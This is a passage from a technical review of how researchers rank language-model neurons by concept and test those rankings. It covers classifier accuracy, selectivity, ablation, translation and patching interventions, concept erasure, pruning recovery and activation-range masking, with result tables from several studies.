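- In the rest, the Gaussian classifier failed early, and the linear classifier did better with a random or reversed ranking than the Gaussian classifier did with its own. Adding neurons sometimes lowered the Gaussian classifier's accuracy, in some cases to below what one would get by always guessing the most common label.

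In about half of the settings, then, someone who compared each probe only with its own ranking could have preferred a ranking no better than random. The failures in the last group occurred where few or no informative neurons had normally distributed activations.

Comparing rankings under the same classifier is fairer. The Gaussian ranking's advantage for small sets also appears with the linear classifier, so the stronger Gaussian classifier does not fully explain it. In most settings, each classifier did best with a proper ranking, worse with a random one, and worst with a reversed one. All three methods therefore put at least some informative neurons near the top.

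### Selectivity

A classifier can also reach high accuracy by memorising words. If "walked" appears in both the training and the test sentences, a flexible classifier may learn to recognise that word from its activations and recall its label, without detecting past tense in general. Antverg and Belinkov measure this with selectivity, a quantity that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019. One gives each distinct word a random label, the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the classifier to predict these labels. The labels have no connection to grammar, so the classifier can do well only by memorising which word has which label. Then

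selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

Suppose one classifier scores 95% on tense and 90% on random labels, and a second scores 90% and 60%. The first is more accurate, but its selectivity is 5 points, compared with 30 for the second, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that the neurons carry information about tense.

Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear classifier was more selective than the Gaussian one in every setting and with every ranking. The Gaussian classifier's higher accuracy therefore came partly from memorising. Memorising helps most with part of speech, because pronouns, determiners and similar classes contain few words, all of them common. In most of the part-of-speech settings, the Gaussian classifier did indeed do well even with a bad ranking.

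Low selectivity means that the classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of the ranking. The ranking may still be good, because low selectivity is a property of the classifier and the data.

### How well random neurons do

Fan and colleagues ran the classifier test on BERT with an unpenalised linear classifier. The table shows its accuracy averaged over all parts of speech and layers. There were as many positive examples as negative ones, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

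| Ranking | 30 neurons | 50 neurons | 70 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 probe | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| L1 probe | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Probeless | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| IoU | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Random | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A classifier reaches an accuracy of 0.81 with 30 random neurons and 0.92 with 100, which matches its accuracy with the top 30 neurons from Probeless. An accuracy of 0.92 from 100 selected neurons would therefore be no evidence for the ranking. The gap between the random and the L2 ranking shrinks from 14 points with 30 neurons to 6 with 100, partly because accuracy cannot rise above 1. With either number of neurons, the random sets lead to about four times as many errors as the L2 probe's sets.

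Fan and colleagues take the high accuracy with random neurons as a sign that the classifier memorises the task. It could also mean that many neurons carry information about part of speech, so almost any 30 would include some of them. Selectivity would help decide between these explanations, because memorisation would be more likely if the classifier could also predict random word labels well from the same neurons.

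The classifier test and NeuronVote rank these four methods very differently. The L2 probe is first by classifier accuracy and last by NeuronVote. Fan and colleagues argue that the classifier test gives an advantage to rankings from similar methods, and an unpenalised linear classifier does resemble an L2 probe more than it resembles Probeless or IoU. But the L2 probe may also select better groups of neurons, including some like E that are useful only with others. That would help someone who wants a small set of neurons from which a linear classifier can decode the concept, but it matters much less to someone looking for neurons that respond to the concept individually.

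### Controls for a fair test

A fair classifier test uses the same classifier for every ranking and repeats the comparison with a second classifier of a different kind. At least one of the two should be unrelated to the method that produced the ranking being tested. If the order of the rankings changes with the classifier, the test does not show which ranking is better.

The test also needs several random sets of each size, because a single set may contain unusually good neurons. A classifier using the top-ranked neurons should be well above all of the random sets in accuracy. Reversing the ranking adds a harder contrast between the top and bottom neurons. If the bottom 100 do as well as the top 100, either the information is spread over the whole layer or the classifier is memorising, and control labels can help distinguish the two.

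A top-k set that beats the full layer doesn't necessarily show that the ranking is good, because the probe may simply work better with fewer inputs. In the experiments by Vankadaru and colleagues, a probe on 500 random neurons outperformed one on the full layer in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the AUROC was 0.859 with 500 random neurons and 0.815 with all 14,336.

Finally, the examples used to test the classifier should not be used to choose the neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald obtained 86.5 to 97.2% accuracy with a few dozen reliably selected neurons, close to the 90.5 to 98.8% of probes on all 9,216. But each text was in the training data for 12 of the 15 selections used to identify those neurons, so the test texts had helped to choose them. This may have raised the accuracy somewhat.

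Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They divided 11 generators into five families, selected neurons and trained the probe on four of the families, and tested it on the fifth. With 91 to 125 neurons, accuracy on the unseen family ranged from 76.3% for Cohere to 93.7% for LLaMA. With all 9,216 neurons, the corresponding figures were 88.6% and 99.7%. This is stronger evidence that the selected neurons carry a signal common to many generators than that the selection matters, because Blicharz and Grunwald did not include random sets of the same size in either comparison.

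## Testing a ranking by changing the neurons

A set of neurons can pass every classifier test and still have no influence on the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov describe the second pitfall of ranking neurons as measuring how much information the neurons carry while overlooking whether the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the neurons, run the rest of the model and examine the output. This also removes the classifier from the comparison, so researchers can't mistake its strengths for the ranking's.

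The model can be split at the chosen layer into two functions. E computes the layer's activations, h = E(w), for a word w, and D turns them into a predicted word, D(h). Changing the k highest-ranked neurons gives a new vector h′. If D(h′) differs from D(h), the later layers depend on those neurons, but not necessarily for the concept, so a good test also checks that nothing in the output changes except the concept.

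### Four interventions

Researchers mostly change neurons in one of four ways. Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a reference set. Translation adds to the activation a multiple of the difference between the neuron's mean activations for two labels. Patching copies in the neuron's activation from another input, called the donor.

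The table shows how much three of the interventions change the activations of the invented neurons on a sports article where each neuron starts at its mean for sports.

| Neuron | Zero ablation | Mean ablation, all topics | Translation from sports to business |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | +0.07 | +0.1 |
| B | −2 | −1.33 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | +3 |
| D | +1.5 | +1 | +1.5 |

On average, patching from a business article makes the same changes as translation, but it also adds that article's random variation. For instance, neuron A might go from 10 to 8.1.

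Zero ablation shows whether later layers depend on a neuron at all, including on its constant level. Neuron A's activation is never near zero, so zeroing it gives the later layers an input they have never received, and the output may change for that reason alone.

Mean ablation keeps a neuron's average activation and removes only its variation between inputs. If performance drops, the model probably depended on that variation. If it doesn't drop, the neuron may be irrelevant, or other neurons may carry the same information. The averages can also form a combination of activations that no real input produces.

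Translation tests whether the neurons control the model's output by moving their values towards the mean for another label and checking whether the model then produces that label. Patching tests much the same thing with values the neurons took on another input, the donor, though the combination of patched and unpatched neurons may still be unusual. The donor usually differs from the target in more than the concept, so it should match the target in length, subject and style as far as possible.

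### Changing the tense, number or gender of a word

Antverg and Belinkov tested their rankings on multilingual BERT in English, Spanish and French. They gave the model complete sentences, which it normally reproduces word for word. For every word with the attribute being studied, they changed the chosen neurons, then used language software to analyse the new predictions.

Their main measure is the share of predictions with the right lemma (dictionary form) but the wrong value (a different grammatical label). In a test of tense, changing "makes" to "made" counts. "Make" does not count because the tense is the same, and "prepared" does not because it is a different verb. The error rate is the share of predictions that differ from the original word, so it includes unintended changes.

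Zero ablation had little effect. In most settings, zeroing about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not raise the error rate. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and" and "if", and with 600 to 700 neurons zeroed it mostly predicted punctuation. The three rankings barely differed, and in some settings ablation worked better from the bottom of a ranking than from the top.

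This doesn't show that the model ignores those neurons, because the error rate changes only when another word becomes the most likely one. For example, Haider and colleagues zeroed half the neurons in one layer of a BERT model that sorts encyclopedia articles into 14 categories. The average probability of the correct category fell by 0.786, but accuracy fell by only 0.028.

Translation worked much better. To change a word from label z to label z′, Antverg and Belinkov replace each chosen activation hⱼ with

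h′ⱼ = hⱼ + αⱼ(qⱼ(z′) − qⱼ(z))

where qⱼ(z) is the neuron's mean for label z, as in the Probeless formula. The coefficient αⱼ falls on a logarithmic scale from β for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the last. They tried values of β from 1 to 12 on separate data and chose 8, because higher values produced more intended changes but also more unintended ones.

Translating the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 gave an error rate of 49%. Intended changes made up 37% of all predictions, or about three quarters of the errors. Zeroing the same neurons gave an error rate of 1% and no intended changes.

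The table shows the share of intended changes at the point where translating more neurons no longer noticeably increases that share, with the number of neurons in brackets.

| Attribute and layer | Linear probe | Gaussian probe | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
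| Spanish number, 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The 24 settings also include English number, Spanish tense and three French attributes. Probeless achieved a higher share than the linear probe in 19 settings and a lower share in 5. It usually needed fewer neurons. But it had the highest error rate, so its top neurons affect more than the attribute in question. Random rankings raised the error rate only a little, and reversed rankings had no effect.

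The result was less clear for XLM-R. Probeless was ahead of the linear probe in 11 settings, behind in 8 and level in 5. For English tense in layer 7, changing the linear probe's neurons produced 34% intended changes, compared with only 9% for Probeless's neurons. On three BERT-type models, each trained on a single language, Probeless was ahead in 13 settings, behind in 8 and level in 3. So the advantage of Probeless depends on the model and the attribute.

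The Gaussian ranking had worked best for a classifier with few neurons, but on XLM-R it came last in all 24 settings. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but that the two are not the same. Redundancy may also contribute. If ten neurons carry the same signal and later layers add them up, the Gaussian ranking's greedy search gains little by picking more than one, and translating that one changes the sum only a tenth as much as translating all ten. Probeless gives all ten the same score, so translation is likely to move them together. The Gaussian ranking can therefore do badly even if the model uses all its top-ranked neurons.

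### Erasing one emotion

Haider and colleagues compared three rankings by concept erasure. They zeroed the top-ranked neurons for one label in a classification task, then measured accuracy on that label and on the others. An ideal erasure would make the model wrong on every example of that label and leave all its other answers unchanged.

The task was to identify which of six emotions a short text expressed. GPT-2 was fine-tuned for this task, and Llama-3.2-3B's prompt included a few solved examples. The table shows the change in accuracy after zeroing the top 30% of neurons, averaged over the target emotions.

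| Model and score | Target emotion | Other emotions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, activation size | −0.735 | −0.103 |
| GPT-2, Probeless | −0.524 | −0.086 |
| GPT-2, probe weights | −0.052 | −0.018 |
| Llama, activation size | −0.805 | −0.511 |
| Llama, Probeless | −0.751 | −0.751 |
| Llama, probe weights | −0.177 | −0.169 |

On GPT-2, ranking by activation size comes closest to the ideal. Accuracy on the target emotion falls from about 0.905 to roughly 0.17, while accuracy on the other emotions falls only slightly more than it does with Probeless. On Llama, all three rankings do much worse. Even with activation size, accuracy on the other emotions falls by more than 0.5, and with Probeless it falls as much as accuracy on the target.

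Zeroing the same neurons for every emotion would explain the identical loss of 0.751. Each emotion would then lose the same amount whether it was the target or one of the others, so the two averages would be nearly equal. The Probeless formula that Haider and colleagues give sums over all pairs of labels, so it does produce a single list for all of them. But a single list could hardly produce the gap between 0.524 and 0.086 on GPT-2. The experiments on the two models may have used different versions of the score, in which case the Llama result is weak evidence about Probeless with a target concept.

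The comparison has three other limits. The GPT-2 figures for activation size are almost identical to those from another experiment in the same paper that zeroed 50% of the neurons, so the share may not have been 30%. In the paper's main experiment on Llama, with the same data and the same nominal share, zeroing the neurons ranked highest by activation size reduced performance on the other emotions by 0.696 instead of 0.511. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between activation size and Probeless. The comparison also has no random control, so it doesn't show how much of the damage would come from zeroing the same number of neurons chosen at random.

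The same scoring method can also look selective in one layer but not in another. Haider and colleagues zeroed the top 20% of GPT-2's neurons by activation size. In layer 12, the target emotion lost 0.57 and the other emotions lost 0.06. In layer 3, the target lost 0.72 and the others lost more, at 0.84.

### Each intervention suits a different score

Ranking neurons by activation size performed best when researchers zeroed neurons, and the Probeless ranking usually performed best when they translated them. The formulas suggest that this is because each intervention makes its largest changes to the neurons ranked highest by the score that performed best under it.

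- Zeroing, as shown earlier, changes neuron j on average by its mean absolute activation.
- Mean ablation shifts the neuron's average on the concept by (1 − p)|Δⱼ|, where p is the concept's share of the reference set and Δⱼ is the difference in means between the concept and the rest. The order of these shifts is the order by absolute difference.
- Translation changes the neuron by αⱼ|Δⱼ|, where Δⱼ is now the difference between the two labels. With two labels, |Δⱼ| is the Probeless score. Probeless puts the largest differences first, where the coefficients are also largest, so no other ranking makes the total change larger for any k.

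The table of interventions shows the same pattern. Zeroing most changes A, which ranks first by activation size; mean ablation most changes B, which ranks first by absolute difference; and translation to business most changes C, which ranks first by the pairwise Probeless score.

Probe weights have the opposite problem. When a probe is trained on raw activations, its largest weights can belong to neurons with small activations, which zeroing barely changes. In the invented example, neuron D has the largest weight, but zeroing it changes its activation by only 1.5. This could largely explain why probe weights did poorly in the erasure test.

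A larger change does not necessarily have a larger effect, since later layers may not be sensitive to it. Another experiment by Haider and colleagues partly separates the size of a change from its effect. They zeroed the top 20% of Llama's neurons for pronouns such as "he" and "they". When they ranked neurons by activation size, accuracy fell by 0.79 on the target pronouns and by 0.35 on the others. With Probeless, it fell by 0.73 and 0.24. The main difference was in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text (the exponential of the average loss per token). Perplexity rose by 8.94 with activation size and by 2.03 with Probeless. The larger changes mostly did general damage, as one would expect if many of the neurons resemble A.

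Replacing neurons with their means gives mixed evidence on whether zeroing does harm mainly by removing constant levels. If it does, mean ablation should do less harm. Haider and colleagues replaced the top 30% of Llama's neurons by activation size with their means on Wikipedia text. On news articles, accuracy on the other topics fell by 0.38 on average, compared with 0.66 under zeroing. But perplexity rose from a baseline of 7 by between 21 and 23, compared with less than 6 under zeroing. This may be because spikes on a few tokens distort the means, so that the replacement values are far from the neurons' usual levels. The loss of constant levels does not by itself account for the damage.

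The choice of intervention gives one score an advantage, but the result also depends on which neurons are changed, not only on how far they move. The clearest evidence is English tense, where the linear probe beat Probeless in all three layers of multilingual BERT, XLM-R and the English BERT model, even though the translation intervention moves the Probeless neurons further.

To test directly whether the size of the change explains which ranking does best, one could try every ranking under every intervention, adjusting the strength so that each set of neurons moves the layer's activations by the same distance. If activation size still did best under zeroing and Probeless under translation, the size of the change could not be the explanation. It would also be ruled out if one ranking did best under all the interventions without any adjustment.

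Translations can also move a neuron far outside its normal range. With a coefficient of 8, translating B from business to sports would raise it from 0 to 16, although its values on sports are 1 and 3. Antverg and Belinkov's experiments show that later layers respond to a large shift in the right direction, but are weaker evidence about how the model uses these neurons at their normal activations.

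### Patching neurons and reading the result with a probe

Blicharz and Grunwald patched the BERT neurons that their L1 probe had selected for detecting AI-written text. They copied the activations of 53 to 92 neurons from an AI-written text into those of a human-written text from the same domain, such as news or reviews. They then checked whether an L2 probe trained on all 9,216 neurons changed its classification from "human" to "AI".

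Patching the selected neurons made the probe reclassify 1.07 to 8.15% of human texts as AI-written, depending on the text generator, compared with 0.08 to 0.79% for random neurons. In the opposite direction, the probe reclassified 0.65 to 5.74% of AI-written texts as human, 7 to 12 times as many as with random neurons. Patching the whole selected set changed 7 to 18 times as many classifications as patching only its top five neurons, so the signal is not confined to a few neurons.

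These results concern the probe, not BERT, because Blicharz and Grunwald edited stored activations and never ran the edited values through the rest of the model. They changed neurons in up to 12 layers at once, but changing an early layer while the model was running would also have altered the later ones. Nobody trained this copy of BERT to detect AI-written text, so it has no detection behaviour to test.

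The probe is linear, so its response follows directly from its weights. If S is the patched set, the probe's score changes by

Σ wⱼ(donorⱼ − targetⱼ), summed over all j in S

On average this is the sum of wⱼΔⱼ over the set. The L1 probe selected neurons that help a linear classifier separate the same two kinds of text, so they should easily outperform random neurons in this test. The experiment confirms that the second probe relies on these neurons, which again shows what one can read from them.

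Mean ablation of the selected neurons lowered the probe's accuracy by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points for five of the six generators. For Cohere, the loss was 1.06 points, compared with 0.06 for random neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is redundant, meaning that it is easy to inject but hard to erase. This is plausible, since thousands of other neurons remain, but mean ablation is also a weaker test than patching. With equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, a neuron's overall mean lies halfway between its two class means, so mean ablation moves the probe's score half as far on average as patching does. Accuracy can also understate the effect of ablation, because the errors it corrects offset new ones.

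### Neurons that can be read but not used for control

Vankadaru and colleagues ran a stronger test by changing neurons in four language models to see whether the models' own answers became more accurate. Their probes had already detected medical hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86.

They steered the models in the layer where detection worked best, using three targets. One was the set of neurons with the highest contribution scores. A neuron's contribution score is the length of the vector it writes divided by the length of the whole MLP output. The other two targets were directions in activation space: the difference between the mean activations for correct and hallucinated answers, and the direction in which activations varied most. As controls, they used random neurons, unrelated directions and an intervention of strength zero.

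| Quantity | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in output, selected neurons | 0.012 | 0.007 to 0.019 |
| Change in output, random neurons | 0.008 | 0.005 to 0.010 |
| Difference | 0.0042 | −0.0002 to 0.0096 |

Steering the selected neurons had a small effect, but in these data it was indistinguishable from the effect of steering random neurons. The chance of a correct answer stayed flat as steering strength increased. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls after correction for multiple tests.

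Some of these tests had little chance of finding an effect. On one dataset, the models hallucinated so rarely that the test split contained fewer than 50 hallucinations, so steering that corrected 5% of them would have changed only two or three answers. The results on the other datasets are more convincing, but they cover only one layer at a time. Vankadaru and colleagues do not rule out that changing several layers or a larger group of neurons together would work.

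There is also reason to expect hallucination to be harder to control than tense. The model can produce both "slept" and "sleeps", so changing the neurons only has to make one more likely than the other. But a neuron that predicts hallucination may reflect the fact that the model doesn't know the answer, and changing that neuron cannot supply the missing knowledge. A fairer test of such a neuron might be whether changing it makes the model express more or less doubt.

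### Concepts that return after pruning

A model that loses an ability when neurons are removed may recover it with other neurons. Lo and colleagues studied this in early 2024 with small models fine-tuned to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They ranked each model's neurons for location names by Probeless score, permanently removed the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the model on the same task.

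| Model and neurons removed | F1 before | After removal | After 2 more epochs | After 8 more epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, top half | 0.937 | 0.034 | 0.915 | 0.928 |
| DistilGPT2, top half | 0.434 | 0.385 | 0.454 | 0.507 |
| DistilGPT2, random half | 0.443 | 0.219 | 0.330 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT lost nearly all its ability and regained most of it within two epochs (passes through the training data). The neurons that ranked highest for location names were originally most common in the last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Neuron 4148 had responded most strongly to tokens such as "1970", "Bronze" and "Egyptian", but after two epochs its top tokens included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues suggest that neurons that already responded to related words could take over most readily.

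The recovery is unsurprising, because training still rewarded the model for finding labelled locations in the data. But it means that the top neurons in a ranking may be necessary for a concept in one version of a model without being the only ones that could represent it. Someone who removes neurons to eliminate an unwanted ability should therefore repeat the test after any further training.

In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons did far more harm than removing the top-ranked half. By the usual logic of ablation, this is evidence against the ranking, although Lo and colleagues take the smaller drop as confirmation that they had removed important features. The random removal may have done more harm because it included about half of the neurons in the model's input embeddings, where damage affects every later layer. Almost none of the top-ranked neurons were in the embeddings.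 A fair control would have removed as many random neurons from each layer as were removed using the ranking. For DistilBERT, there is no random comparison for the drop to 0.034, so it is unclear how much of that loss the ranking explains.

### A test protocol

The following procedure avoids the main problems in these experiments.

1. **Choose the outcome in advance.** Write down which change in the output would count as success and what should stay the same. If the model has no output that expresses the concept, this test is not possible, and a probe's response is no substitute.
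2. **Divide the examples into three parts.** Rank the neurons on one part, choose the layer, k and strength on another, and report results only from the third.
3. **Use at least two interventions.** Patching from closely matched donors and mean ablation are a good pair, because one tests whether the neurons can change the output and the other whether the model needs them. For translation, start with a coefficient of 1, which moves a neuron by exactly the difference between the two means. Researchers can also restrict an intervention to the range of activations typical of the concept.
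4. **Run the model from the changed layer onwards.** Record the probability of the relevant outputs as well as the most likely one.
5. **Compare with matched random sets.** Draw at least 20 sets with the same number of neurons in each layer and similar typical activations. Wilam's ablation of neurons for Python constructs shows why the second condition matters, since large activations alone can increase the damage. Add the reversed ranking and the top neurons for an unrelated concept.
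6. **Equalise the size of the change.** When comparing rankings, adjust the strength so that every set moves the layer's activations by the same distance, and report the results with and without this adjustment.
7. **Vary k.** Start with a single neuron and increase the number until the intended effect stops growing. A test of 30% of a layer says very little about the order of the first ten neurons.
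8. **Measure side effects.** Report accuracy on related concepts and perplexity on ordinary text.
9. **Report the difference from the controls with an interval.** State how many test examples could have changed, and correct for the number of models, datasets and layers tried.
10. **Follow up a negative result.** Change larger groups of correlated neurons together, in case they back each other up, or ablate the rest of the layer and see whether the chosen set is enough to preserve the behaviour.

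## When one neuron ranks high for several concepts

A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts, such as past tense and the names of cities. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons and so uses the same neuron for several. Haider and colleagues also cite evidence that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when a network has enough neurons for every concept. Removing such a neuron to suppress one concept may damage the others.

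A neuron can rank high for two concepts without responding to either in particular, so a search for polysemantic neurons can't rely only on checking which ones rank high for more than one concept.

### Neurons in two top sets

Haider and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to classify film reviews from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative. They ranked its neurons for each label by mean absolute activation and compared the top 30% of the two rankings. The sets shared more than 60% of their neurons, whereas two random sets of that size would share 30%. Haider and colleagues conclude that the top neurons are highly polysemantic.

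That conclusion assumes that the shared neurons encode both labels, but mean absolute activation also gives a high rank to neurons whose activations are large on every input, such as neuron A in the invented example, or outlier dimensions. If the label had no effect on any neuron, the two rankings would differ only by sampling noise and their overlap would be close to 100%. An overlap above 30% is therefore not evidence that the shared neurons carry information about either label.

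Even a neuron that carries information about several labels need not be polysemantic. Suppose its activation is around 2 on positive reviews and around −2 on negative ones. It gets the same score for both labels and can rank high for both, but it tracks a single concept, sentiment.

A contrast score would remove neurons like A, but the comparison would then need more than these two labels. Each neuron's absolute difference in means is the same for "positive" as for "negative", so the overlap would be 100% whatever the neurons encode. The signed difference would reverse the ranking and give an overlap of zero.

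Using more labels helps only partly if each input has exactly one label. Neuron B responds only to sports, but by absolute difference it also ranks second of the four neurons for business, because its activation on business articles is lower than its average on the other topics. A better test would use two concepts that can occur independently, such as past tense and sports news, each with its own closely matched negatives. If the two concepts' top 30% lists by standardised difference still shared far more than 30% of their neurons, many neurons would respond to both concepts.

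Another result from Haider and colleagues suggests that neurons with large activations on every input account for part of the overlap. In a GPT-2 model that sorts encyclopedia articles into 14 categories (the DBPedia-14 dataset), 11 neurons were in the top 5% for every category. The top 5% contains about 38 neurons, and 14 random sets of that size would almost never share even one. It is more plausible that these 11 neurons have large activations on every input than that each encodes 14 separate concepts.

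Such neurons may still carry information in how their activations vary. In the model trained on AG-News, a dataset of news articles on four topics, neuron 480 is in the top 5% for every topic. Its activations still partly separate the topics, unlike those of neuron 675.

### One range per concept

Haider and colleagues therefore propose attributing a concept to a range of a neuron's activation instead of to the whole neuron. If the neuron has mean μ and standard deviation σ on examples of the concept, the range is

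μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ

For normally distributed activations, the activation range covers 98.76% of the concept's examples. To erase the concept, activation range masking zeroes a top-ranked neuron only when its activation falls inside this range.

Suppose neuron B's activations follow a bell curve within each topic. On sports, its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so the range is 2 ± 2.5, or −0.5 to 4.5. An activation of 3 becomes 0, and an activation of −1 is unchanged. On business articles, B has a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation, so 69% of its activations there also fall in this range and become 0. The same calculation for the other neurons gives the following results.

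| Neuron | Range for sports | Business activations inside the range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 to 15 | 99% |
| B | −0.5 to 4.5 | 69% |
| C | −2.5 to 2.5 | 31% |
| D | −2.125 to −0.875 | less than 0.1% |

Range masking has almost the same effect on A as zeroing the whole neuron, but it barely changes D's activations on business articles. In general, if a neuron's mean activations for two concepts are d standard deviations apart and their spreads are equal, the share of the second concept's activations inside the first one's range is about Φ(2.5 − d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share falls to 5% when the means are about 4.1 standard deviations apart. A neuron with that much separation would distinguish the two concepts almost perfectly by itself, with an AUROC of 0.998.

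A narrower range would affect fewer examples of other concepts, but also fewer examples of the target concept. Haider and colleagues tested different widths on GPT-2 with AG-News. Widening the range from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations on each side lowered accuracy on the target topic from 0.90 to 0.61, but accuracy on the other topics fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. At 4.5 standard deviations, accuracy on the target was barely lower, at 0.60, while accuracy on the other topics fell to 0.88. The choice of 2.5 standard deviations is therefore reasonable, at least for this model and dataset.

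### Range masking against whole-neuron masking

Haider and colleagues compared the two kinds of masking on the neurons with the highest mean absolute activation for each label, using the top 50% in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the changes in accuracy. The last column comes from a separate analysis, which used AUROC to measure how much a neuron's activations on two labels overlap. It gives the share of combinations of a neuron and a pair of labels with an overlap above 50%.

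| Model and dataset | Target, whole neuron | Target, range | Other labels, whole neuron | Other labels, range | Overlap above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | −0.871 | −0.849 | −0.155 | −0.063 | 50% |
| GPT-2, emotions | −0.735 | −0.737 | −0.103 | −0.044 | 52% |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −0.810 | −0.782 | −0.154 | −0.015 | 20% |
| Llama, AG-News | −0.934 | −0.935 | −0.660 | −0.484 | 56% |
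| Llama, emotions | −0.795 | −0.797 | −0.696 | −0.594 | 76% |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | −0.992 | −0.986 | −0.912 | −0.663 | 48% |

The losses on the target are nearly equal, as expected, because the range contains almost all of the target's activations and the two interventions affect them almost identically. The columns for the other labels show how the interventions differ. Range masking did less damage to those labels in all six cases, but in Llama they still lost about half to two thirds of a point of accuracy.

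Range masking also did less harm to general language ability. Masking whole neurons for AG-News topics raised Llama's perplexity on ordinary text from 7.0 to 12.8, while range masking raised it to 8.0. Whole-neuron masking lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 0.53 to 0.51, and range masking did not lower it.

The probabilities that GPT-2 assigned to the correct topic are less favourable to range masking. On AG-News, the average probability for the other topics fell by 0.223 under range masking and by 0.163 under whole-neuron masking. Much of this difference comes from one target topic. When Haider and colleagues erased it, the other topics lost 0.510 in probability under range masking and 0.037 under whole-neuron masking, and they also lost more accuracy (0.080 against 0.024). One possible reason is that zeroing a neuron on some inputs and not on others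 creates a jump in its activation that the later layers were not trained on.

### How separate the ranges are

The overlap figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that each concept has its own activation range. In GPT-2 on AG-News, activations on two topics overlapped by more than 50% in half of the cases, and by less than 25% in only 23%. For Llama on the emotions dataset, the overlap was below 25% in only 4% of cases.

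Even a 25% overlap is substantial. If 0% overlap corresponds to an AUROC of 1 and 100% to an AUROC of 0.5, then 25% corresponds to 0.875. For normal distributions of equal spread, this puts the two means 1.6 standard deviations apart, and about 81% of one label's activations fall inside the other's range. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions partly overlap and that their method can't fully separate the concepts.

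Their examples from Llama also look more like positions on a scale than separate compartments. For two neurons, they collected science or business articles at the bottom, middle and top of the range for that topic, and had another language model describe them. For neuron 1525, science articles in the middle were typically about computer chips, those at the bottom leaned towards world news and sport, and those at the top leaned towards business. But they gave that model the topic labels and the position of each group, so its descriptions are weak evidence.

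However, range masking does help more when labels overlap less. In GPT-2, it reduced the damage to other labels by 90% on DBPedia-14, where the labels overlap least, and by 57 to 59% on the other two datasets. In Llama, the reduction was 27% on DBPedia-14 and AG-News but only 15% on emotions, where the overlap is greatest. This pattern would be less expected if range masking helped only because it changes fewer activations.

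The strongest support comes from the version of the earlier pronoun test that ranked Llama's neurons by Probeless score. Averaged over six target pronouns or pairs of pronouns, range masking lowered accuracy on the target as much as whole-neuron masking did, but it lowered accuracy on the other pronouns by only 0.06 instead of 0.24. The benefit of ranges therefore doesn't depend on a score that favours neurons like A.

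The size of the change to the neurons may matter as much as restricting the change to a range. Haider and colleagues also tested scaling Llama's activations down on DBPedia-14 instead of zeroing them. The averages over the 14 target categories follow.

| Intervention on Llama, DBPedia-14 | Target | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing inside the range | −0.99 | −0.66 |
| Scaling down whole neurons | −0.71 | −0.32 |
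| Scaling down inside the range | −0.70 | −0.23 |
| Scaling down most near the middle of the range | −0.69 | −0.19 |

Scaling down whole neurons did half as much damage to the other categories as zeroing activations within the range, but it also had a weaker effect on the target. When the effect on the target was roughly equal, using ranges reduced the damage further, though by a smaller amount. A control that changed the same number of activations at random would show how much of this further reduction comes from the ranges themselves.

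### Ranking the features of a sparse autoencoder

The other response to polysemantic neurons is to rank the features of a sparse autoencoder instead. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe the usual design in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. An encoder turns a layer's activation vector x into a longer vector a, and a decoder reconstructs x from it:

a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps most entries of a at zero. Each entry is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W₂ is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Because there are more features than neurons, two concepts that share a neuron can in principle have separate features. (MLP neurons can sometimes serve as well without this extra step, as Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement.)

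In practice, many features still rank high for more than one concept. Mahran and Simbeck trained sparse autoencoders on a small model of nineteenth-century novels and scored each feature by average precision for 11 concepts, such as marriage, family and wealth. They then measured how far a feature's second-best concept fell short of its best:

polarity = (AP of best − AP of second) / AP of best

The average polarity was 0.22 to 0.27 in layers 4 to 8, so the second concept typically scored about three quarters as high as the first. Some of this overlap occurs because one prompt can have several labels. For example, "His wife" counts as marriage, male and female, so a feature that responds only to marriage will also score well for the other two.

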